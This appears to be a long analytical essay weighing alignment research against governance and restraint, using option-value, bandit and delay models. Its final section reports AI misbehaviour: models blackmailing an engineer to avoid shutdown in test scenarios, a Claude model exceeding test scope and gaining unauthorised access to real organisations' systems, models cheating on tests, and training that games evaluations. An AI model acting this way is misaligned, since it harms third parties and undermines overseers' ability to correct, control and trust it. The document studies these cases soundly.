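Whether new evidence keeps arriving after a shift to governance depends partly on who shifts. A single institute that leaves research can still read other people's results, but if every alignment researcher left, there would be no new results to read.

The example also shows the difference between two quantities that economists have often treated as one. Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's option value was equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning, given that the choice has been kept open, and Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of keeping it open. When d is one half, a field that stays in research first averts 11 points if it learns whether alignment is tractable and 8 if it doesn't, so learning is worth 3 points. An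 immediate shift averts 10, so staying is better by only 1 point. The other 2 points make up for starting with the option that looked worse. Showing that research would teach the field a lot is therefore not enough to show that the field should stay.

### Evidence that comes too late or says too little

So far we have assumed that the evidence is always right. Suppose instead that it is right with some probability, which is the same whether or not alignment is tractable. The table gives the values of d and k above which each flexible plan beats an immediate and permanent shift to restraint.

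| Chance that the evidence points the right way | Stay first if d is above | Shift first and keep a way back if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 65% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 60% or less | never | never |

At 60%, an encouraging result would raise the chance that alignment is tractable from 40% to only 50%, where research and restraint are worth the same. Evidence that can't change the decision has no option value. With the likelihoods assumed earlier, good behaviour in today's models would raise the chance from 40% to only 43%, and bad behaviour would lower it to 25%. The field should prefer restraint in both cases, so it would gain nothing by waiting to see how the models behave.

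Bernanke argues that uncertainty gives no reason to delay if it is unlikely to lessen soon. So anyone who argues for staying in research because we don't yet know whether alignment is solvable also needs to say what researchers will find out, and by when.

How soon research must settle the question depends on how quickly the opportunity for restraint is likely to close. If the annual hazard of its closing for good is 20%, d falls to one third after 5.5 years. A field should then stay in technical research only if research will settle the question before that. If the evidence is only 80% reliable, the limit falls to 2.2 years.

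In management research, *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* reaches a similar conclusion about firms. It models firms that see only noisy signals of an investment's worth, and finds that under some conditions more uncertainty makes it better to commit to one path than to stay flexible. A firm that keeps adjusting to misleading signals can do worse than one that ignores them.

### What is hard to reverse

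The values of d and k depend on what a field would lose by shifting when it should stay, and by staying when it should shift. Nobody has measured these losses for AI safety, but the main ones are fairly clear.

| What can be lost | How a field loses it | Can it be recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and research groups | By leaving research | Partly. People can return, but a team that has learned to work together may take years to rebuild. |
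| Political windows | By staying in research | Sometimes. An accident or an election may open another, at a time nobody can choose. |
| Credibility | By campaigning on a danger that doesn't appear on schedule, or by assuring governments that research is going well when it isn't | Slowly. |
| A weak industry | By staying in research | Hardly. Investors, employees and customers who depend on a technology will defend it. |
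| A world without the technology | By staying in research | No. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. |

The first row lowers k, and the second, fourth and fifth lower d. Lost credibility can lower either one. A campaigner who gave a date for disaster and was wrong will find it harder to win restraint later, and a researcher who became known as a campaigner may lose access to companies' models.

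Three of the five losses come only from staying too long, but that count doesn't settle whether to stay or shift, because one of the three may be far off. If governments are years from considering a treaty, a team can spend another year on research without missing the chance to influence it. By contrast, a research group can disappear within months of losing its funding.

Environmental policy has the same problem. People who want quick action on pollution point out that damage to an ecosystem may be permanent. The OECD notes, in its discussion of cost–benefit analysis, that the cost of a policy can be irreversible too, since firms may have to buy equipment that has only one use. Uncertainty about the damage can then be a reason to act early, to protect the ecosystem, or to wait, to avoid wasting the equipment. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the possible damage and the cost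 of the policy.

The irreversibility of human extinction is a strong reason to act on AI risk, but it doesn't favour restraint over research, even though people sometimes use it to settle the question. Extinction could follow if a field neglected restraint and failed to solve alignment, or if it abandoned a solvable alignment problem and then failed to win restraint. The possibility of extinction raises the stakes in both cases without changing d or k.

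A field can also give up some research now to make a later move easier. Suppose a small governance team reduces research by half a point but raises d from 0.5 to 0.7, because it knows the legislators and has a draft bill ready. Staying first then gains 1.2 points in exchange for the 0.5 lost. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar result for firms deciding whether to adopt AI. Uncertainty raises the value of both a small trial and waiting, but the trial is better only if what the firm learns to do is worth more than the trial costs. By the same test, a governance team that never meets a legislator would not be worth the research given up for it.

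### The band of inaction

A field may have to change direction more than once, and each change has a switching cost. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should enter only if the price rises above one threshold, and leave only if it falls below a second, lower threshold. Between the two is a band of inaction, in which the firm should stay as it is, whether active or idle. Dixit found that this band is wide even when entry and exit costs are small.

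A simplified example shows why uncertainty can favour staying. Suppose research and governance work each produce some number of points of benefit a year, and the gap between them drifts up or down by about 1 point in a typical year. Each switch loses the field 1 point, and the discount rate is 10% a year. If the gap never changed, the field should switch as soon as the other line of work was ahead by 0.1 points a year, which is 10% of the point lost by switching. Because the gap drifts, the field should wait until the other line is ahead by about 1.2 points a year. A smaller lead may well vanish, and the field would then lose another point by switching back. Even if each switch lost only 0.1 points, the required lead would still be about 0.5 points a year.

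Two people with identical beliefs can therefore be right to do different things. An experienced alignment researcher may be inside the band and right to stay, while a graduate with no career to abandon should go wherever the next year's work is worth more. The band also makes shifts long-lasting, because a field should leave research only when the evidence is well past the break-even point, and return only when the evidence is well past that point in the other direction.

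Switching costs also mean that the Gittins index, a rule that scores each option separately, is not always optimal. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) proves that no such rule is always optimal, even if every switch costs the same.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to leave alignment. If she would be leaving for a government post she is sure to keep, the difficulty of coming back is irrelevant, because she never will. If she would be leaving for a campaign that may collapse within a year, she may want to come back, and the harder that is, the more reluctant she should be to go. The score for alignment would have to include how hard it is to return only in the second case, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the alternative.

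Weitzman's rule for opening boxes still holds, as Banks and Sundaram note, because the searcher pays for each box only once and can return to it for free. An organisation that sets up a policy team and keeps it through lean years is closer to this case than one that hires and disbands a team with each change of strategy. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching Costs*, a later paper, describes an index method that gives each option two scores, one for continuing with it and one for switching to it, but these scores only partly identify the best plan. A field therefore has to compare whole plans, including what it would do if the first move went badly.

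### Going slowly while the risks become clearer

The same theory can also apply to society's choice about the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude that if a technology raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous, an economy should adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves more quickly. The new technology may or may not be one that leads to a disaster. If it is, the disaster has the same chance of striking each year, so each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one. When a disaster strikes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language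 models even after learning that they harm students. Gradual adoption limits how many sectors can be stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

They illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that any given sector is trapped. The damage in a sector is one to five times its output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. Under their formula, no sector adopts the new technology for about 18 years. Half have adopted it by year 35 and all by about year 43, when the chance of a disaster has fallen to around 3%.

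A faster-growing technology should take even longer to spread through the whole economy. If it grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Rapid growth makes a disaster worse, because the damage rises with the technology's capability. It also means that waiting a few years hardly reduces the benefits, since most of them lie far in the future. Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can improve on leaving firms alone.

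This economic argument for restraint is respectable and doesn't depend on risk aversion. But several of its assumptions make restraint look easier or more useful than it may be for AI. The model limits the technology's use but not its development, so the technology keeps improving at full speed even while nobody uses it. A halt to development would give up that improvement. The model also has a single economy, with no rival that might adopt the technology first. Finally, it assumes that the technology's capability affects how much damage a disaster does but not how likely one is, which is why years without a disaster are so reassuring. If the main danger comes from systems far more capable than today's, a decade without a disaster from weaker systems would be much less reassuring.

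The most important assumption here is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it mainly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. The same reasoning applies to the choice between research and restraint. If the only way to get evidence is to do something, there is a case for doing it first, as long as a bad result would still leave time to stop.

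That condition is much easier to meet for a chatbot in a school than for an AI system that could resist being switched off. Gans's argument seems the better one for the chatbot. But the first clear evidence of harm from the second kind of system might itself be irreversible harm, in which case learning by use has no option value.

### An option that nobody will use

All of these calculations assume that the decision-maker will change course when the evidence warrants it. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that firms often make this assumption without good reason. A firm approves a risky project because it can stop later, and then it doesn't stop. Paying for a project in stages limits the possible loss only if somebody is able and willing to refuse to fund the next stage.

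A team can prove that its project works, but it can hardly ever prove that the project cannot work, because another year or another method might succeed. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Projects also change direction as they go, so a team that misses its original target can usually point to a promising new one. Alignment research has both features. When one method fails to scale to larger models, researchers learn something about what to try next, and they don't have to conclude that the whole problem cannot be solved.

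Incentives add to the problem. An executive with twenty projects can see each one as an option to drop. The manager of a single project knows less about the alternatives and may lose her position if it closes. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology firm had a list, known as "death row", of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving. In AI safety, a large funder is in the executive's position and an alignment researcher is in the project manager's. The researcher also knows the most about whether the work is succeeding, so the funder has to rely on the judgement of the people who have the most to lose if it isn't.

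This can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose a late shift would keep 60% of restraint's value. Staying in research first is then worth 11.6 points, compared with 10 for shifting at once. But if there is only a 50% chance that the field would leave after learning that alignment was intractable, staying is worth 9.8, and the field should shift now. Staying first makes sense only if the chance of leaving is at least 56%.

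Adner and Levinthal propose setting milestones, deadlines and a narrow goal before a project starts. They acknowledge that a firm with such rigid rules will sometimes close a project just as it discovers something valuable that nobody had planned for. This drawback may be serious in a young science, where many useful results come from work that was aimed at something else. A field that won't accept such limits can still have good reasons to stay in research, but the freedom to leave later is not one of them.

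The warning applies equally to a field that shifts first and intends to return. A failed bill doesn't prove that the next one will fail, and a campaign organisation has staff, donors and a public position to protect. If alignment began to look tractable, the organisation's leaders would have to tell their supporters that the money should now go to research.

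## Does restraint replace research or make it worth more?

Technical research and restraint may affect each other's value, but the bandit and option models treat them as rivals, with effort on one doing nothing for the other. Economists call two activities substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal return on the other, and complements if more of one raises that return.

Research and restraint are substitutes if either could avert a catastrophe alone. Suppose extra work adds 10 percentage points to the chance that alignment research succeeds. If restraint has no chance of success, the extra work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. If restraint already has an 80% chance of success, the same work lowers the risk by only 2 points, because restraint would have prevented the catastrophe anyway in four out of five cases.

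Restraint and research are complements if restraint only delays the technology. Research may then need the extra time to finish, and the delay achieves little unless researchers use it. If averting the catastrophe takes both, the same 10-point increase in research's chance of success lowers the risk by 8 points when a delay is 80% likely, and doesn't lower it at all when a delay is impossible.

Amodei treats restraint and research as complements, since he wants a slower pace to allow more time for alignment work. A ban meant to last, like the long halt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants, is closer to a substitute for research.

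### Buying time for research

A toy model, made up here as an illustration, shows how a field should divide its effort if delay is useful only for the research it allows. The technology will arrive in T years. The field puts a share, a, of its effort into research and the rest into restraint, which would buy D years of delay if everyone worked on it. Measured in years of work at full strength:

*research done = a × (T + D(1 − a))*

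Moving the first 1% of effort from research to restraint loses 1% of the research the field could do in the T years it has left. It also adds 1% of D, the number of years the field would gain if everyone worked on restraint, and almost the whole field can spend that added time on research. So the move is worthwhile only if D is greater than T, meaning that restraint could more than double the time left. In that case, the best share of effort for research is (T + D)/(2D). If D is smaller than T, everyone should stay in research.

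With five years left and up to ten years of delay available, the field does the most research by keeping 75% of its people in research and moving the rest to governance. It then works for 7.5 years at three-quarters strength and does 5.6 years of research, a modest gain over the 5 it would do without any delay. Moving half its people would erase that gain, because ten years at half strength is again 5 years of research. Restraint matters more when time is short. With one year left, the best share to keep in research is 55%, which triples the research done compared with no delay. The best share never falls below half, however easy delay is to win.

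This answer doesn't depend on the chance that alignment is solvable, p, or on the success rate, λ. The chance of solving alignment in time is p(1 − e^(−λ × research done)), which is highest when the field does the most research, whatever p and λ are. Someone who thinks alignment is 90% likely to be solvable and someone who thinks it is 10% likely should both keep 75% of the field in research. Years without a breakthrough, which matter so much in the bandit model, wouldn't change the split.

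Both quantities matter again once restraint has value of its own. Suppose work on restraint might also win a lasting ban, which would avert the catastrophe without any research. The chance of winning a ban rises in proportion to the share of the field working on restraint, reaching 20% if the whole field does.

| Chance that alignment is solvable | Success rate (λ) | Best research share if restraint only buys time | Best research share if it may also win a lasting ban |
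|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 75% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 75% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 75% | 5% |

People who argue about whether to leave alignment research may therefore really disagree about what restraint could achieve. If they can hope for at most a few extra years, their opinions about the difficulty of alignment are irrelevant.

The model also assumes that nobody outside the field does alignment research, but AI companies do, and a delay gives their researchers more time too. If outsiders did as much useful research as the whole field could, the best share of the field's effort to spend on research would drop from 75% to 25%. This holds only if the outsiders keep doing their research during the delay.

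### What a delay has to contain

Some pauses would allow little research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes a plain pause, in which an AI company uses all its computing power to serve customers, from a pause in which the company shifts computing power from building stronger models to safety research.

Li Gan, an economist, divides the danger into state hazard, which builds up month by month while a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard, which comes from moving to a stronger model. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. If nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the pause adds months of state hazard without reducing the step hazard that follows.

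Gan then asks when a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the main example, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the risk limit, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months even with all of a company's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no way of dividing the computing power can keep both promises.

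If safety research is productive enough, the gains from a pause are large. In this example, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One such plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The example shows how productive research must be for a pause to work this well, but it can't show whether research is that productive, because, as Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

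Research can also help restraint last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a rival six months behind, with the United States and China in mind. Either could cheat in secret, so the agreement holds only if each would have time to respond to the other's cheating. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which would let a cheating country advance faster. A cheating rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. From month 18.9 on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

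If both countries also do matching amounts of safety research and can verify each other's, the agreement can last until month 25.5, because the research makes the pause more valuable to both and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring would help more, extending the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Inventing cheaper monitoring counts as governance work, but the safety research that prolongs the pause is ordinary technical research.

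The exact number of months depends on Gan's assumptions about what each country stands to gain or lose. But the AI Futures Project's proposed pause would last five years, roughly twice as long as the longest of these cases. A field that moved everyone into campaigning for such a pause would neglect some of the work that could keep the pause in place.

### How long a delay is worth having

The toy model measures how much research gets done, but not what people lose by waiting for a technology that could save lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs that loss against the safety gained by waiting. It takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

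He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Compared with never launching, launching now would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

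Waiting makes sense if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as:

*share of the risk removed each year × current risk > 2.5% × (1 − current risk)*

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%. The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates.

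| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

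Very slow and very fast progress in safety work both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during a delay that hardly changes the risk, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. The longest delays are best when progress is at a rate in between. Never launching is best only when the risk is above 97% and safety work achieves nothing.

Faster research shortens the restraint people need but makes it more valuable. With an initial risk of 50%, an immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average. If safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, no delay improves on that. At 10% a year, the best delay raises the average to about 910 years, and at 90% to about 1,330. Someone who campaigns for a ten-year pause implicitly assumes that alignment work will make moderate progress, and the actual pace is an empirical question.

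The best delay also depends on how people value the future. A discount rate of 3% a year makes distant centuries of life count for less, so there is less reason to hurry. For a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, this raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. Adding the assumption that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before raises it to 4.4 years.

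The delays in the table are too short because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant annual death rate of 2.5%. The actual rate is 0.75%, which would lengthen the 9.4-year delay to about 20 years. The right delay is somewhere between the two, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

### When to pause, and what to do with test results

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* later supposes that researchers learn most just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when they can study the system itself. In one example, safety work removes 5% of the risk a year for the five years before that point. It then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

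In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which is how long the two fast phases last. The first four months of that pause remove about 30% of the remaining risk, while a year's delay before the system exists removes only 5%. If people could also choose when the system arrives, the best plan would be to skip the five slow years and still pause for 1.3 years.

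If he is right, a field should work to make a late pause possible rather than push for a pause now. But he chose the rates himself, and he assumes a finished system will stay safely in the laboratory until its developers decide to launch it. A system that could escape or deceive its testers would be dangerous before the pause began, and time spent on safety before building it would be worth more.

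The last version of the model adds safety tests. At first nobody knows whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The best plan is then to launch once the results are good enough, instead of on a fixed date. In a case where the system already exists, people wait 1.4 years on average if its initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

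Tests can lengthen or shorten the average delay. In that case, where safety work removes 5% of the risk a year in the five-year phase, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to 5.05, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work removes 10% a year instead, tests shorten the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2, though the average risk at launch rises slightly. The overall benefit is below 4% in every case, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He says tests are useful only if the people in charge base their decisions on the results. Adner and Levinthal doubted that firms would do so when the results were grounds for stopping a project.

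Bostrom also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could damage research. Companies might replace serious safety work with paperwork, or development might move into military programmes that are worse at alignment. An angry industry might cut safety researchers' funding and influence. But a failed campaign could bring in money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause. Whether restraint and research are complements therefore depends partly on how people pursue restraint.

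### Whose lives count

Most objections to Bostrom concern his standpoint, which counts only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this reckless. He also thinks the calculation ignores what those people want. He expects that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would think the question mad and few would answer even 1%. He objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

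Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which an author lets readers take away a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka similarly argues that a reasonable paper would have put its central assumptions up front. Bostrom responds by asking whether anything could be further up front than the title, whose second half is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". His point about the title is fair, but in the abstract he also states without qualification that building superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, and that comparison depends on the standpoint named in the title.

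Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, points out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. He defends the person-affecting view only as one component of a more complicated ethics.

A third commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Even a mild concern for people not yet born therefore makes the delay much longer.

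The best delays change further if extinction is all that counts. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, the figure Carlsmith uses. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4. At 1% progress a year, it is about 170 years, whereas Bostrom would launch at once. Waiting becomes pointless only if progress is slower than about 0.1% a year. Much of Bostrom's case against a long halt therefore depends on his standpoint, but his finding that the best delay depends on the pace of safety work does not.

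Some readers also objected that superintelligence isn't the only possible route to longer lives. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medicine greatly reduced death rates first, the best delays would be longer, in one case 6.3 years instead of 1.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, so in his main results he in effect assumes that it won't happen.

### When failure on one side is good news for the other

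Research and restraint may also be linked through what failure at one teaches about the other. Klein (2010), in *Learning and Experimentation in Strategic Bandit Problems*, has a chapter written with Sven Rady on "negatively correlated bandits". Two players each have a safe arm and a risky arm like those of the exponential bandit, and exactly one of the risky arms is good. The players might be two drug companies, one of which thinks that a virus causes a disease while the other blames a bacterium. The longer the virus company goes without finding a drug, the more likely it is that the other company is right:

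*odds on arm 1 = starting odds × e^(−λ × (years spent on arm 1 − years spent on arm 2))*

If both companies work equally hard and neither succeeds, the odds don't change. With the numbers from the earlier alignment example, a company working alone should give up when its chance falls below 7.7%. The two companies' chances add up to 100%, so they can't both be that low, and at least one company always has reason to continue. A planner who cared about both companies would have both work whenever each had a chance between about 18% and 82%.

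Alignment and restraint may both be possible, or neither may be, so another year without a breakthrough in alignment is not by itself a reason to think restraint is more achievable.

Klein and Rady also consider the case in which both risky arms may be bad. Suppose there is a 40% chance that only alignment is achievable, a 40% chance that only restraint is, and a 20% chance that neither is. After five years of work on alignment without a breakthrough, with λ at 0.2, the chance that restraint is achievable rises to 54% and the chance that neither is rises to 27%. If people had instead worked on both at full strength for those five years without a breakthrough in either, the chance that neither is achievable would be 40%. Klein and Rady describe this as growing "collective pessimism", which can make both players stop.

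There are also reasons to expect alignment and restraint to succeed or fail together. A fierce race between companies leaves less time for alignment and makes agreements harder, and better tools for understanding models would help with both alignment and inspections. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both are achievable, a 40% chance that neither is, and a 10% chance of each alone. The same five years of failure in alignment then lower the chance that restraint is achievable from 50% to 36%. The chance that alignment is achievable falls further, to 27%, so restraint still becomes more promising relative to research, but by less than it would if failure in alignment made restraint more likely to be achievable.

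Negative correlation is more plausible when a failure is public. Visible harm from a model could make a government willing to accept limits, and a reassuring record could make limits harder to win. A year in which nobody solves alignment will have neither effect unless researchers tell people about it. A company's failure to find a drug only reveals what causes the disease, but these failures change what governments are willing to do, so they can make restraint easier only if politicians hear of them and believe them.

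Bad news about alignment can also change how much restraint is worth, even if it doesn't affect whether restraint is achievable. A lasting ban becomes more valuable because nothing else is likely to prevent the catastrophe, while a temporary pause becomes less valuable because researchers are less likely to make use of it. Someone who decides that alignment can't be solved therefore has more reason to campaign for a ban but less reason to seek a two-year pause, which would do little more than delay the catastrophe by two years.

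## What evidence shows whether alignment can be solved in time?

The choice between a lasting ban and a short pause depends partly on whether researchers can solve alignment before superhuman AI arrives. Relevant results came out almost every month in 2026, but most are only weak evidence because they were likely whether or not alignment can be solved in time.

### How far a result should move belief

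Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that alignment can be solved in time by a result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if alignment can be solved in time divided by its probability if it can't. Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of succeeding if alignment can be solved in time and a 60% chance if it can't. A success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it would raise a 50% belief to 60%. A failure is four times as likely if alignment can't be solved in time (40% against 10%), so it would lower a 50% belief to 20%.

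The failure moves belief three times as far because it is more surprising. Someone with a 50% belief gives the experiment a 75% chance of succeeding, which would raise her belief by 10 points, and a 25% chance of failing, which would lower it by 30. On average, she should expect no change. If she is sure that next year's results will make her more hopeful, she should be more hopeful already.

Ten independent successes of this kind would raise the probability that alignment can be solved in time from 50% to 98%. But suppose all ten depend on whether today's models are easy to align, which is 90% likely if alignment can be solved in time and 60% likely if it can't. The first success then shows that today's models are easy to align, which raises the probability to 60%, and the other nine add nothing. A few companies produce most of the leading models by broadly similar methods, so ten encouraging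 papers about those models are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

### Training that carries over

Anthropic's models used to misbehave in some fictional scenarios, such as one where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these scenarios the model acted on its own and used tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

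Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

They then got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the text by using quite different material, conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement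 learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

The advice experiment is much stronger evidence that alignment can be solved in time than the fall from 22% to 1% is. A model will usually do better on a test after training on similar cases, so that fall is nearly as likely if alignment isn't solvable in time as if it is. But if training could instil only narrow habits, training a model to advise users would hardly change its own behaviour. Someone who gave the advice result an 80% chance if alignment is solvable in time, and a 50% chance if it isn't, should raise their probability that it is solvable from 50% to 62%.

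Training on cases like those in a test can also make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved test scores without improving the results of separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

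OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before the last stages of its training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference to the model's scores in realistic tests of conversation and work as an agent. By contrast, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on the documents they were given beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their own results might depend on details of Anthropic's training, and that they didn't fully understand why the methods work. Until someone explains why documents matter in one company's experiments and not in another's, we should expect a mixture of successes and failures whether or not alignment can be solved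 in time.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, reports results from the best of many datasets, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The best result is more useful for judging whether a solution exists, but the common result matters more when predicting whether a company in a hurry will end up with one.

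Lindsey mainly describes a change of direction at Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim at a full understanding of how neural networks work and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. These changes suggest that neither of these leading teams expects to reach full understanding soon. They are weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because Lindsey explains the change partly by the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and a team would feel that need even if full understanding were possible in the end.

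### Behaviour in tests and outside them

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

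In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests that mistakenly gave the models internet access. Their instructions said they were in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The size of that total makes the record look better than it is, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

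In the *System Card* (September 2026) accompanying its new model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that current models are already safe, but weaker evidence about whether alignment can be solved in time, since we would expect accidents with half-finished methods either way. If such incidents have an 80% chance of happening if alignment is solvable in time and a 95% chance if it isn't, observing them lowers a 50% belief that it is solvable in time to 46%.

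The next model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was still low. Outside tests also looked good at first. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran tests that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%.

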